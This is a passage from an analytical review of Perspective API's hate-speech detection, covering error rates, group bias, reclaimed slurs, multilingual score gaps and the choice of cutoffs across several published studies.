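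The difference comes largely from how researchers collected the texts. Mathew and colleagues used a word list to collect HateXplain, so even the posts their workers labelled normal often contain words common in abuse. ToxiGen's hateful statements lack such words. A score that responds strongly to offensive vocabulary will therefore be too high for many harmless HateXplain posts and too low for many hateful ToxiGen statements. SBIC has some of both problems, since by Hartvigsen and colleagues' count 71.5% of its posts contain no explicit language and the other 28.5% do.

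The HateXplain error rates also cover more than hate speech, because the auditors apparently counted offensive posts as hate. On a balanced sample, the error rates would imply an accuracy of 68.6%, but the paper reports 70.6%. The figures agree if 59.4% of the sample was counted as hateful, and the same share fits the other four services to within a fraction of a point. Hateful and offensive posts together make up 59.4% of the full HateXplain dataset (5,935 hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal posts), so the auditors apparently did not balance this sample. Neither error rate depends on the balance, so both remain usable as measures of how well Perspective finds offensive posts in general.

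SBIC's figures are also slightly inconsistent. The error rates imply 61.6% accuracy on balanced data, but the reported accuracy is 60.1%. A sample that was about 55% hateful would explain the difference, but the paper gives no such figure.

Some of the flags counted as wrongful on HateXplain may be correct. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a review of 597 test posts on which a new model disagreed with the dataset's labels. Two researchers judged 335 of these problematic, including posts labelled normal that contained derogatory language about a group. The review covered only disagreements, so the share of bad labels in the whole dataset is probably lower. Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of the services' mistakes on HateXplain and ToxiGen. They considered 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives hateful and were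 unsure about another 11%. Even if all of these were hateful, about three quarters of the flags would still be wrong.

### How far to trust the best and worst results

Perspective's AUC of 0.972 on Civil Comments is close to the 0.97 to 0.99 that Jigsaw reports from its own tests. But Jigsaw had the comments labelled using its own definitions, and it may have trained Perspective on some of them. Amazon did even better on this dataset and, according to the pilot study, may have used it for training. The auditors also kept only comments on which all annotators agreed, which removed many difficult cases. The result is good evidence that Perspective reproduces Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, but weaker evidence of how well it detects hate speech on other sites.

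ToxiGen has the opposite problem because it was designed to be difficult. For about 5% of the statements, ToxiGen steered GPT-3 towards text that another detector, HateBERT, would misclassify. GPT-3 also sometimes wrote statements that didn't match their intended labels. In a check of 125 prompts without this steering, raters agreed that 95.2% of the statements intended to be harmless were harmless, but only 67.7% of those intended to be toxic were toxic. If the audit had relied on the intended labels, many of the statements counted as Perspective's misses would have been harmless.

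Hartmann and colleagues avoided the worst of this by using only statements that people had rated and whose ratings agreed. When they reviewed a sample of the mistakes, they still disagreed with ToxiGen's labels more often than with HateXplain's. Across both datasets, they considered 11% of Perspective's supposed misses harmless and were unsure about another 12%. Labelling errors on that scale could not explain a miss rate of 75%. However, even correctly labelled statements may not be typical of what people post. SBIC consists of real posts, so Perspective's 55% miss rate there is better evidence that it misses implicit hate in practice.

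### Differences between groups

To compare groups without a cutoff, the auditors used the pinned AUC, which mixes texts about one group with texts from the whole dataset. These are Perspective's results:

| Group | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 94% | 89% | 90% |
| Muslims | 89% | 90% | 86% |
| Asian people | 91% | 76% | 85% |
| Disabled people | 95% | – | 82% |
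| Jewish people | 93% | 90% | 81% |
| Black people | 87% | 77% | 75% |
| LGBTQ people | 86% | 89% | 73% |
| Latino people | 98% | – | 72% |

The order of the groups differs between datasets. Of all the groups, Perspective ranked texts about Latino people most accurately on Civil Comments and least accurately on ToxiGen. Some samples are small, with 130 Civil Comments texts about Latino people and 202 ToxiGen statements about women. Gaps of a few points may therefore be due to chance, but the 18-point gap between women and Latino people on ToxiGen is too large for that.

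Hartmann and colleagues call the pinned AUC the most reliable measure of its kind, although Borkan and colleagues had already replaced it. Hartmann's team tried to balance each group's sample, which should reduce one of the measure's known faults. But one still can't tell from a low value whether harmless texts about a group score too high or hateful ones score too low, and these problems require opposite changes to the cutoff.

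The texts about each group also differ in content, so the auditors ran a swap test as well. They drew up 34 pairs of neutral terms, each matching a minority group with a dominant one, such as "gay" and "straight" or "Muslim" and "Christian". They swapped the terms in 25,738 sentences built from Dixon and colleagues' templates and in 9,190 from HateXplain. For each sentence they calculated

gap = score with the dominant group's term − score with the minority group's term.

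A negative gap means that the sentence scored higher when it named the minority. The gaps for LGBTQ terms were negative for every service and both sets of sentences, and overall they were larger than those for any other group. The average gap for "gay" was −0.24. The gaps for women and Black people were small, and sentences about Latino people usually scored lower than the same sentences about white people. On the HateXplain sentences, Perspective gave lower scores to those about Latino and Asian people than to the versions about white people. The auditors drew no conclusion about disabled people, for whom they had only 31 pairs.

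A gap of 0.24 can raise a harmless sentence's score from 0.3 to 0.54, above a cutoff of 0.5. The gaps were generally smaller in hateful sentences, probably because the rest of the sentence had already brought the score close to 1.

The small gap for Black people seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' finding that naming Black people raised Perspective's score. The two tests use different baselines, however. Jin and colleagues compared each group with the median of seven groups, whereas the swap test compares it with one dominant group, whose name may itself raise the score. An example in the paper, averaged over all five services, shows the effect:

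| Sentence | Score | Same sentence with the dominant group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Being Black is fun" | 0.31 | 0.33 ("White") | 0.02 |
| "Being Female is fun" | 0.16 | 0.18 ("Male") | 0.02 |

Both gaps are 0.02, but the sentence about being Black scores almost twice as high as the one about being female. A client that uses one cutoff for all comments would be much closer to flagging the sentence about being Black.

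### Which words drive the mistakes

The auditors then used SHAP, a method for estimating how much each word contributes to a score. It hides different combinations of words, records how the score changes, and averages the changes for each word. The method takes so many queries that the auditors applied it only to texts the services had misclassified, and the Perspective part ran for two weeks.

On HateXplain, the words that contributed most to Perspective's wrongful flags were "gay", "fucked", "loser", "coward" and "balls". Only "gay" names a group. The other words suggest that many of the flags came from insults and swearing, which the toxicity, insult and profanity scores are meant to detect. Using the identity-attack score alone might therefore have produced fewer of these errors.

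On ToxiGen, the words behind Perspective's wrongful flags included "terrorist", "queer" and "black". That fits the auditors' general conclusion that the services rely on group names, but the evidence for Perspective is thin because it wrongly flagged only about 47 of roughly 3,900 harmless statements (1.2%). The main words behind its failures to flag hate included "lucky", "protect" and "greatest". Friendly words seem to have lowered the scores of hostile statements.

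The auditors sorted a sample of the mistakes by type. Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% of Perspective's wrongful flags, compared with 15% to 27% for the other services. Another 23% of Perspective's wrongful flags were non-hateful uses of slurs, and 6% were non-hateful profanity. Among the texts Perspective missed, the largest category was implicit hate, at 24%. Another 8% referred to the target group by an unusual name that the service apparently did not recognise. These figures are shares of the mistakes, so they don't show how often Perspective flags neutral mentions in general. But they suggest that the harmless-text training Jigsaw began after the "I am a gay man" episode had some effect.

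### What the auditors ask of providers

Hartmann and colleagues want providers to publish cutoffs for particular uses, tutorials and warnings about known weaknesses. For example, a provider that trained its model mostly on explicit hate should tell clients that the model may miss implicit hate. The auditors credit Jigsaw with doing more than its rivals, since it offers some guidance on cutoffs and explains that a comment scoring 0.9 isn't necessarily worse than one scoring 0.7. Google leaves its clients to define and test their own cutoffs, OpenAI advises them to choose carefully, and the auditors found no guidance from Amazon or Microsoft.

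In the Weizenbaum Institute's *Lost in Content Moderation* (2025), an interview about the audit, Hartmann adds that providers should recalibrate their models together with NGOs and the affected communities. Recalibration could help Perspective a good deal on ToxiGen, because its ranking there is already fairly good. It would help less on HateXplain, where an AUC of 70.2% means many harmless posts score above hateful ones.

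Error rates at several cutoffs, reported separately for explicit and implicit hate, would be more useful to a client than a recommended cutoff for each use, because the same newspaper may receive both crude insults and polite contempt. The audit gives these rates at only one cutoff, so a client who wants to know them at 0.3 or 0.8 still has to test Perspective on a labelled sample of its own comments.

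## Reclaimed slurs and the judgement of the groups concerned

A client that tests Perspective on its own comments needs people to label them, and reclaimed slurs make it hard to decide whom to ask, because the same sentence can be friendly from one writer and hostile from another. Members of the group that the slur targets are the obvious choice. Two research teams followed up earlier signs of problems by comparing group members' answers with Perspective's output.

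### Drag queens and dialect

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, scored tweets by prominent American drag queens for toxicity. A significant number of the accounts had higher toxicity levels than white nationalists' accounts. LGBTQ people sometimes trade mock insults as a way of coping with hostility, and the model could not distinguish these from real insults. But toxicity covers all kinds of rudeness, and white nationalists can write politely, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the identity-attack score.

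Dialect can raise a score in the same way. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), a greeting in African American English that contains the reclaimed n-word scored 90% for toxicity, while "What's up, bro!" scored 7%. Spelling alone can also raise a score. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.04 for "I can't forget you" and 0.24 for "Cant fuhgit you". The labels may be part of the cause. When Sap and colleagues told crowd workers that a tweet was probably in African American English, the workers were less likely to say that it could offend anyone.

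### Slurs in sentences by gender-queer authors

For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) took 109 tweets in which non-binary users had used an LGBTQ slur without apparent hostility, and made eight versions of each, every one with a different slur. Six transgender or non-binary annotators shared the work of judging the resulting sentences. They judged each sentence twice, first supposing that its author belonged to the group the slur targets and then that the author did not. They considered 15.5% of the sentences harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second.

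The paper doesn't say which Perspective attribute or cutoff it used. On the 464 sentences whose wording made clear that the author belonged to the group, Perspective's precision was 0.08, so 92% of its flags were wrong. Precision was this low partly because few of the sentences were harmful. The published recall figures for all five models are multiples of one fifteenth, and together with the precision figures they imply that only 15 of the 464 sentences were harmful. Perspective caught 7 of these and wrongly flagged about 80 of the other 449, a false positive rate of about 18%. By the same calculation, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged more than half of the 449.

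Precision was low mainly because few of the sentences were harmful. Even the 18% figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary posts by gender-queer users, because Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that another toxicity model, Detoxify, had scored as highly toxic.

### Asking each annotator twice

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues extended this method to the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) and the b-word ("b*tch") in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026). They gathered about 12,000 Twitter posts, added examples from existing hate-speech datasets, and chose 100 texts for each slur.

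They recruited annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks for people who work in the field. Each annotator picked one slur that targets a community they belonged to and labelled its 100 texts. For each text, they said whether they would want a moderation model to report it as hate speech if the author was a member of the group, and whether they would if the author was an outsider.

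Twenty-one people finished the task. The paper reports in one place that six annotated the n-word, six the f-word and nine the b-word, but in another that nine annotated the f-word and six the b-word. The answer counts fit the first version, with 600 possible answers per question for each of the n-word and the f-word and 900 for the b-word. The panels are very small and come from an unusual profession, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that the annotators represent their communities.

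The researchers then compared the share of annotators who would report a text with Perspective's identity-attack score for it. If two of six annotators would report a text that scored 0.70, the gap is 0.70 − 0.33 = 0.37. Over the 100 texts for a slur,

average gap = sum of |share who would report the text − score| ÷ 100.

Zero would be perfect agreement. The table adds the share of all answers that favoured reporting, calculated from the paper's counts.

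| Slur | Supposed author | Answers in favour of reporting | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | Member | 24% | 0.42 |
| n-word | Outsider | 54% | 0.14 |
| f-word | Member | 29% | 0.31 |
| f-word | Outsider | 56% | 0.30 |
| b-word | Member | 41% | 0.18 |
| b-word | Outsider | 56% | 0.22 |

A text has only one score, so the difference between a slur's two gaps comes entirely from the annotators' answers. For the n-word, the scores were fairly close to what the annotators wanted for an outsider's post but far from what they wanted for a member's. Chance and colleagues conclude that the model in effect scores the n-word as if the author were from outside the Black community. The scores for the f-word fitted neither case well, and those for the b-word fitted members' posts slightly better.

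The gap of 0.14 shows that Perspective's n-word scores lay in roughly the right part of the scale for outsiders, but it is hardly evidence that the scores picked out the worst texts. If six annotators answered at random, each favouring a report 54% of the time, a detector that gave every text a score of 0.54 would have an average gap of about 0.17. The gap of 0.42 for members is too large to be explained by random answers alone.

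Chance and colleagues also calculated correlations between the scores and the annotators' answers. The correlation was weakest for the f-word and, among members' posts, strongest for the b-word. But the researchers had used Detoxify to choose only texts with high or low identity-attack scores. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so those texts probably have very high or low Perspective scores too. Such a sample tends to show a stronger correlation than ordinary posts would. The b-word texts form two clusters, so part of the agreement there may come from the selection.

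### Cutoffs for a word that never scores low

According to Chance and colleagues, Perspective gave no text containing the n-word an identity-attack score below 0.40. But in their table of examples, the share of people who would report one such text is 0.67 higher than its score. Since a share can't exceed 1, that score can't be above 0.33. Either the 0.40 minimum has an exception or the table has a mistake.

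With a cutoff of 0.3, the detector would flag all, or all but one, of the texts containing the n-word, effectively banning the word.

A cutoff of 0.5 would spare only texts scoring between 0.40 and 0.50. The paper doesn't report how many there were, but the averages give a rough idea. For members' posts, the average share of annotators in favour of reporting was 0.24 and the average gap between that share and the score was 0.42, so the average score was at most 0.66. It was close to 0.66 if the score exceeded the share for nearly every text, which is likely when so few annotators wanted a report. A cutoff of 0.5 would then flag most of the texts. This is consistent with HateCheck, where Perspective at that cutoff flagged all 19 sentences containing the reclaimed n-word.

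Even a cutoff of 0.7, the bottom of the range that Jigsaw recommended to researchers, would flag some plainly friendly uses. In one text, the writer says someone is drunk "just like me" and the writer's friends, and uses the n-word for all of them. Its score was 0.74 higher than the share of annotators who would report it if a group member wrote it. Since a share can't be negative, the score was at least 0.74, and at most one of the six annotators can have wanted it reported. By the same reasoning, two other texts must have scored at least 0.73 and 0.72. If no annotator wanted these three texts reported, a cutoff of 0.8 would not flag them.

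A higher cutoff can help when friendly texts score lower than hostile ones, but not when the texts are identical and only the authors differ. Suppose a site receives 100 different texts containing the n-word, each posted once by a member of the group concerned and once by an outsider, and only the outsiders' posts count as attacks. Both copies of a text get the same score, so any cutoff treats them alike. A cutoff that catches 80% of the attacks also flags 80% of the harmless posts, and the AUC is 0.5.

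When a text contains a reclaimed slur, a client can consider which mistake would be more common, flagging a group member's use of the word or missing an outsider's attack. If both mistakes are equally bad, the client should flag the text when more than half of the people who post it are outsiders. A forum with mostly Black members and a general newspaper could therefore rightly make opposite decisions about the same sentence with the same score.

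Knowing who wrote a comment would help, but Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities for this purpose because it would support surveillance. Even when Dorn and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the author belonged to the group and gave it four worked examples, its precision on members' sentences rose only from 0.18 to 0.31, so more than two thirds of its flags on those sentences were still wrong. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current one might make better use of the same information.

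### When members of the group disagree

The comparison with annotators assumes that their answers are a sensible target. Jigsaw's study of raters had already found differences between groups, and Chance and colleagues found large ones within them. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected from random answers.

Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and about 0 when answers are random. Chance and colleagues treat 0.80 as high. The last column below is an estimate based on alpha and the share of answers that favoured reporting.

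| Slur | Supposed author | Alpha | Texts on which two annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | Member | 0.17 | 30% |
| n-word | Outsider | −0.06 | 53% |
| f-word | Member | 0.17 | 34% |
| f-word | Outsider | 0.24 | 37% |
| b-word | Member | 0.20 | 39% |
| b-word | Outsider | 0.25 | 37% |

When an outsider wrote the n-word, the annotators' answers agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. This could happen if the annotators followed different general rules. For example, if three of the six would report every such text and the other three would report none, alpha would be about −0.2. The paper doesn't show whether the annotators split this way.

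Some of the disagreement may come from the task. The annotators had no training and saw each post without its author or conversation. One person thought of Beyoncé when reading a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment", while another saw no meaning in it. Dorn and colleagues, who gave their annotators a detailed definition of harm, report much higher agreement, with a Cohen's kappa (a similar measure) of 0.80 for members' sentences and 0.60 for outsiders'. But they also removed 88 sentences on which annotators had given opposite answers, and a definition can make people's labels agree without changing what they would want a site to remove.

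Better instructions would not remove the personal differences found in the interviews. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they thought it belonged to gay men who aren't trans. To that interviewee, a gay man who uses the word in a friendly way is an outsider, although a survey might group them both under "LGBTQ".

This makes it hard to say what the correct label is. If two of six annotators would report a text, a majority vote labels it harmless, while a rule that requires only one objection labels it hate speech. Chance and colleagues tried both rules and measured the distance between the resulting labels and Perspective's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the n-word written by a member, the distance was 0.27 under the one-objection rule and 0.74 under majority voting, although Perspective's scores were the same in both cases. For the b-word written by a member, the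 choice of rule hardly mattered (0.36 and 0.38).

A client that reports only how well scores agree with annotators on average can also miss that the scores match some groups' views better than others'. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that for posts in African American English, Perspective's scores correlated better with women's ratings of racism than with men's.

One response is to let each reader choose a cutoff. This suits readers who differ in how much hostility they tolerate, and nobody has to settle on a single label. But a reader who wants to see the n-word when friends use it, and not when strangers use it as an insult, has the same problem as the newspaper, because the score doesn't distinguish the two uses. Chance and colleagues cite a participant in an earlier study who objected to a separate n-word switch for this reason.

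### Hostile uses of the same words

Raising the cutoff spares more reclaimed slurs, but it also misses more slurs that members of the same groups want reported. The annotators favoured reporting more than half the time if an outsider had written the text. They also wanted some uses by members reported, including 41% of cases involving the b-word.

When Dorn and colleagues attributed the sentences to outsiders, Perspective's precision was 0.80 and its F1 score was 0.41, which implies a recall of about 0.28. It missed more than 70% of the sentences that the annotators considered harmful, and 20% of the sentences it flagged were false alarms.

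Recall on real attacks is probably higher than that. The sentences came from non-binary people's own tweets, and in one template the author wishes for another coworker who shares their identity, which they name with a slur. An outsider might cause harm by writing this, but few would write it, and most real abuse is more openly hostile.

Chance and colleagues' examples include more natural insults. The limits in the table follow from the printed gaps, because the share of annotators who would report a text must be between 0 and 1.

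| Text | Identity-attack score |
|---|---|
| A remark about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, using the British slang word | at least 0.70 |
| An order to shut up, with the f-word as part of the insult | at most 0.10 |
| "I'm a big black b*tch and I love it!" | at least 0.55 |
| "B*tch, you haven't played sports a day in your life" | at most 0.27 |

If these figures are right, a cutoff of 0.5 flags the remark about cigarettes and the proud self-description but misses both insults. No cutoff could correct such an ordering, because any cutoff low enough to catch the f-word insult would also flag the remark about cigarettes. The figures may be unreliable, though, since the doubtful n-word figure comes from the same set of examples.

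A site with moderators could exempt texts containing these words from automatic deletion and have a moderator review them. The moderator can look at the profile, the conversation and the reply, none of which the annotators saw. This protects reclaimed uses better than a high cutoff does, but only if the site selects texts by the words they contain. If it sends only high-scoring texts for review, the moderator won't see an insult that scored 0.10.

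## German-language comments at several cutoffs

Almost all the results so far come from English text. In June 2024 Weber and colleagues tested Perspective on reader comments from German newspaper websites. They tried three cutoffs on the same comments, which the audit of commercial services did not do.

### Newspaper comments at 0.38, 0.5 and 0.8

The comments come from a collection that Keller, Auch and colleagues (2024) describe in *HOCON34k*. Twenty-nine volunteers labelled 34,223 comments but agreed only moderately, so the researchers made a smaller set from the labels of the twelve who agreed best with a lead expert, a community manager at a large publishing group. These labels therefore largely follow that expert's idea of hate speech. Weber and colleagues used the test portion of the smaller set, which has 1,592 comments, 329 of them labelled hateful.

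They requested six Perspective scores for each comment (toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat) and counted the comment as hate speech if any of the six exceeded the cutoff. They compared the results with those of three other detectors:

- GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, which they gave a definition of hate speech and either no, one or four labelled examples.
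- OpenAI's moderation service.
- A baseline that Keller and colleagues had built by training a German BERT model on other comments from the collection.

Because the newspapers' moderators worried most about missed hate, Weber and colleagues ranked the detectors by a combined score that favours recall. It is the average of two measures. One is the F2 score, a relative of F1 that counts each missed comment as heavily as four wrongful flags:

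F2 = 5 × hits ÷ (5 × hits + wrongful flags + 4 × misses).

The other is the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between the detector's decisions and the labels, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The false positive rates in the table are derived from the study's other figures.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, cutoff 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 15% | 0.56 |
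| Perspective, cutoff 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 5% | 0.48 |
| Perspective, cutoff 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.1% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.52 | 0.68 | 16% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, one example | 0.47 | 0.77 | 23% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, four examples | 0.51 | 0.69 | 17% | 0.69 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.38 | 0.70 | 30% | 0.63 |
| Trained baseline | 0.33 | 0.85 | 46% | 0.65 |

A cutoff of 0.8 is in the middle of the range Jigsaw recommended to researchers. At that cutoff, Perspective flagged seven of the 1,592 comments. Six of the seven were hateful, so precision looks high, but Perspective missed the other 323 hateful comments.

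The combined score is a poor guide to how useful a detector is. A detector that flagged every comment would score about 0.53, counting its correlation as zero. That is better than Perspective's score at cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.8, and only slightly worse than its score at a cutoff of 0.38.

Comparing the two models at similar false positive rates is fairer. GPT-4o without examples wrongly flagged 16% of harmless comments and caught 68% of hateful ones. Perspective at a cutoff of 0.38 wrongly flagged 15% but caught only 47%, and a different cutoff would not close that gap.

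The moderation service's lead is less certain, because it flagged twice as many harmless comments. The bell-curve model from section 5, fitted to Perspective's results at 0.38 and 0.5, suggests that a still lower cutoff with a false positive rate of 30% would catch 67% to 70% of the hateful comments, compared with the moderation service's 70%. Most of the service's lead over Perspective may therefore come from the choice of cutoff.

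Weber and colleagues suspected that some labels were wrong. Three annotators rechecked 313 comments on which GPT-4o disagreed with the label, and changed 201 of the labels. GPT-4o's best combined score rose to 0.83 and Perspective's to 0.66. But the annotators rechecked only these disagreements, so every change turned a GPT-4o error into a correct answer. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour GPT-4o.

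The new labels also don't fully explain Perspective's improvement. Relabelling a comment can't change whether Perspective flags it, yet judging from the published figures, Perspective flagged 341 comments at 0.38 in the first test and 291 in the second. Its scores or the settings must have changed in between. The language setting is known to affect results. When Weber and colleagues did not specify the language, Perspective returned errors for some dialect comments, and those comments were counted as harmless.

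### What the "any attribute" rule does to the errors

Recall and the false positive rate are at least as high under this rule as they would be for identity attack alone. The same is true of the auditors' use of the highest score (section 5).

How much higher the rule's false positive rate is depends on how often the attributes wrongly flag the same comments. Suppose that each of the six wrongly flags 3% of harmless comments. The rule's false positive rate is then 3% if they all flag the same comments, and 18% if no two flag the same comment.

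Using identity attack alone could raise or lower precision. At a cutoff of 0.38, the rule flagged 154 hateful comments and 187 harmless ones. If identity attack alone had flagged 60 of those hateful comments and 30 of the harmless ones, precision would have risen from 45% to 67%, while recall would have fallen from 47% to 18%. The actual figures are unknown because Weber and colleagues did not report the attributes separately.

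The broad rule suits the labels because the collection's definition of hate speech includes insults, threats and obscene language as well as racism, sexism and religious hatred. One example labelled as hate speech in the GPT-4o prompt is a remark that people with smaller brains have bigger mouths. The remark is an insult but doesn't attack anyone's identity, so a good identity-attack detector should not flag it.

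Even so, the identity-attack score did poorly at a cutoff of 0.8. By itself, it could have caught at most six of the 329 hateful comments. If just 100 of those comments were attacks on someone's identity, its recall on them was at most 6%.

### Open antisemitism, coded antisemitism and criticism of it

Mihaljević and Steffen (2023), in *How toxic is antisemitism?*, report identity-attack scores separately. They scored 3,642 German posts from the COVID-19 pandemic, about 3,200 from Telegram and 400 from Twitter. Researchers had labelled 679 of the posts as expressing or discussing antisemitism, and had sorted most of these into three kinds:

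- Explicit antisemitism attacks Jews openly.
- Coded antisemitism blames a supposed elite, such as "high finance" or the Rothschilds, without mentioning Jews or Israel.
- Post-Holocaust antisemitism exploits the victims of the Holocaust, for example when opponents of vaccination wear a yellow star marked "unvaccinated".

| Posts | Median identity-attack score |
|---|---|
| Explicit antisemitism | 0.83 |
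| Post-Holocaust antisemitism | 0.63 |
| Coded antisemitism | 0.53 |
| No antisemitic content | 0.33 |

An identity-attack cutoff of 0.8 would flag more than half of the explicit posts but fewer than half of the coded ones. Lowering it to 0.5 would flag at least half of each kind. The toxicity score did worse at 0.5, missing about a third of the explicit posts and more than half of the other two kinds. Across all 679 posts, 72% scored above 0.5 for identity attack and 49% for toxicity.

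Those percentages overstate the advantage of identity attack, because about a quarter of the 679 posts criticise antisemitism. Critical posts had higher median scores than antisemitic ones for every attribute tested except threat. Some of that difference may come from how the researchers chose the posts. Judging by the percentages they report, nearly all the critical posts were tweets, which they found by searching for words related to antisemitism. Most of the antisemitic posts came from Telegram channels, which they did not search by keyword.

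A sentence saying that the Holocaust was unique in its contempt for humanity and its consequences for the world scored 0.93 for identity attack and 0.79 for toxicity. "The Holocaust did not happen" scored 0.07 and 0.13. Any cutoff low enough to flag the denial would also flag the other sentence.

Mihaljević and Steffen then changed the wording of 89 openly antisemitic posts that used words for Jews. In four tests they replaced or marked those words, and in a fifth they added the hashtag "#Juden" ("#Jews") at the end. The table gives the number of posts that scored above 0.5.

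| Change | Identity attack | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 69 |
| "Zionist" instead of "Jew" | 84 | 59 |
| "Globalist" instead of "Jew" | 73 | 49 |
| "Satanist Freemason" instead of "Jew" | 86 | 76 |
| Triple parentheses around the word, an antisemitic symbol | 85 | 66 |
| "#Juden" added | 87 | 73 |

"Globalist" brought another 12 posts below the cutoff for identity attack and another 20 below the cutoff for toxicity. The code word might help writers avoid detection more at a cutoff of 0.8 than at 0.5, because a fall in score from 0.9 to 0.7 takes a post below 0.8 but leaves it above 0.5.

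Adding "#Juden" to all 679 posts raised the share scoring above 0.5 from 72% to 96% for identity attack, and from 49% to 68% for toxicity. The hashtag is not an attack, and some of the posts defended Jews. Scores changed most for short posts, by as much as 0.7, and hardly changed for posts of more than 2,000 characters. If Perspective processes only the first 501 characters, as mentioned in section 1, a hashtag at the end of a long post would not have affected its score.

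### The same text in two languages

A cutoff that a newspaper has tested on English comments will work for German ones only if equally hostile comments get similar scores in both languages. Nogara and colleagues, whose study appeared in its final form in 2025, found that equally hostile English and German comments get different toxicity scores.

Nogara and colleagues compared 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in Austria, Germany and Switzerland and 0.023 in the other countries. To check whether people in German-speaking countries might just write ruder tweets, they also machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. In a sample of 10,000, the German version typically scored 0.085 higher. Italian tweets scored about the same as their English translations.

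Nogara and colleagues found a similar gap when they translated Italian tweets into both German and English, which suggests that the German originals don't score higher than their translations just because machine translation can soften insults. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones, although encyclopedias contain little abuse in any language.

A score difference of 0.085 matters a great deal near a high cutoff because few texts reach it. With a cutoff of 0.7, a site would remove about ten times more of the German tweets than of their English translations. Across all the cutoffs tested, the median increase in removals was 430%.

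Subtracting 0.085 from every German score would not fix the problem, because the gap was much larger for tweets with high German scores. Part of that pattern comes from how the tweets were selected, since selecting those with high German scores also favors tweets that Perspective overrated in German. The German scores were also oddly distributed, with ten exact values making up more than 10% of them, so moving the cutoff slightly past one of those values could reclassify many comments at once. Nogara and colleagues ruled out umlauts and found no particular words that explained it.

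They did not test identity attack, but the earlier YouTube study from section 1, *Catalyst of hate* (2023), suggests that it had a similar problem. Czymara and colleagues checked by hand how well their identity-attack cutoff of 0.9 picked out ethnic insults. Precision was about 0.5 for the French and English comments but only 0.2 for the German ones. Recall was 0.7 for the German comments and 0.3 for the British ones.

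In the hand-checked samples, 5.4% of German comments and 6.3% of British ones were ethnic insults. Section 1, following Nogara and colleagues' summary, wrongly gave these figures as the shares of comments scoring above 0.9. Together with precision and recall, they imply that a cutoff of 0.9 wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless German comments and 2% of harmless British ones. The German comments would have needed a higher cutoff to match the British rate.

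The newspaper study, in which a cutoff of 0.8 flagged almost nothing, is hard to compare with the YouTube study. It used a later version of Perspective, and the YouTube comments came from videos about Islam and migration, where even harmless comments often name a group. The newspaper result is also consistent with Nogara and colleagues, because German scores can be too high compared with English ones and still be too low for a cutoff of 0.8 to catch much hate. If a cutoff removes one English tweet in 10,000, removing ten times as many in German still affects only one tweet in 1,000.

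The same comment can score higher or lower in another language than in English. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*, a harmless comment by a self-described gay man scored 0.30 for toxicity in English, 0.71 in German and 0.05 in French. A cutoff of 0.5 would flag only the German version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. To treat these comments the same way as their English versions, a platform would need a higher cutoff for German and a lower one for Hindi.

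### Afrikaans and Russian at 0.7 and 0.9

In *A Federated Approach to Few-Shot Hate Speech Detection for Marginalized Communities*, Ye, Wisiorek and colleagues (2024) tested Perspective's toxicity score on sentences in Afrikaans and Russian. The Afrikaans sentences are about Black people and LGBTQ people, and the Russian ones are about LGBTQ people and Ukrainian war victims. Speakers of each language collected or wrote the sentences and made sure that harmless ones contained profanity too.

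| | Share marked hateful | Part of that share with profanity |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 40.2% | 51% |
| Perspective, cutoff 0.7 | 13.1% | 71% |
| Perspective, cutoff 0.9 | 3.4% | 86% |

Even if every flag was correct, Perspective caught at most about a third of the hateful sentences at a cutoff of 0.7 and a twelfth at 0.9. These limits are approximate because the human and Perspective percentages seem to come from slightly different sets of sentences, with profanity in about 48% of one set and 50% of the other. Most of the sentences that scored above 0.9 contained profanity, a larger share than at 0.7.

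Perspective supports Russian but not Afrikaans, and the combined figures don't show how much worse it did in Afrikaans at a cutoff of 0.7. Its poor Afrikaans results probably account for much of the missed hate. In Russian, its F1 score at that cutoff, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes, was 0.75 for sentences about LGBTQ people and 0.81 for those about war victims. Raising the cutoff to 0.9 lowered both scores by about 0.2.

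For Russian, 0.7 was clearly the better of the two cutoffs, although 0.9 avoided flagging some friendly sentences with mild swearing. Perspective did not reliably flag sentences containing "khokhly", a Russian slur for Ukrainians, or "moffie", an Afrikaans slur for gay men, at either cutoff. A cutoff low enough to catch those sentences would probably flag many harmless ones too, because the model doesn't seem to recognise the words as slurs.

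## Finding and counting hate when it is rare

In most of the English test collections so far, about half or more of the texts were hateful. On social media, the share is closer to one post in a hundred or less. This difference changes what share of a detector's flags are right and how much a researcher can learn by counting them.

### A random sample of one day on Twitter

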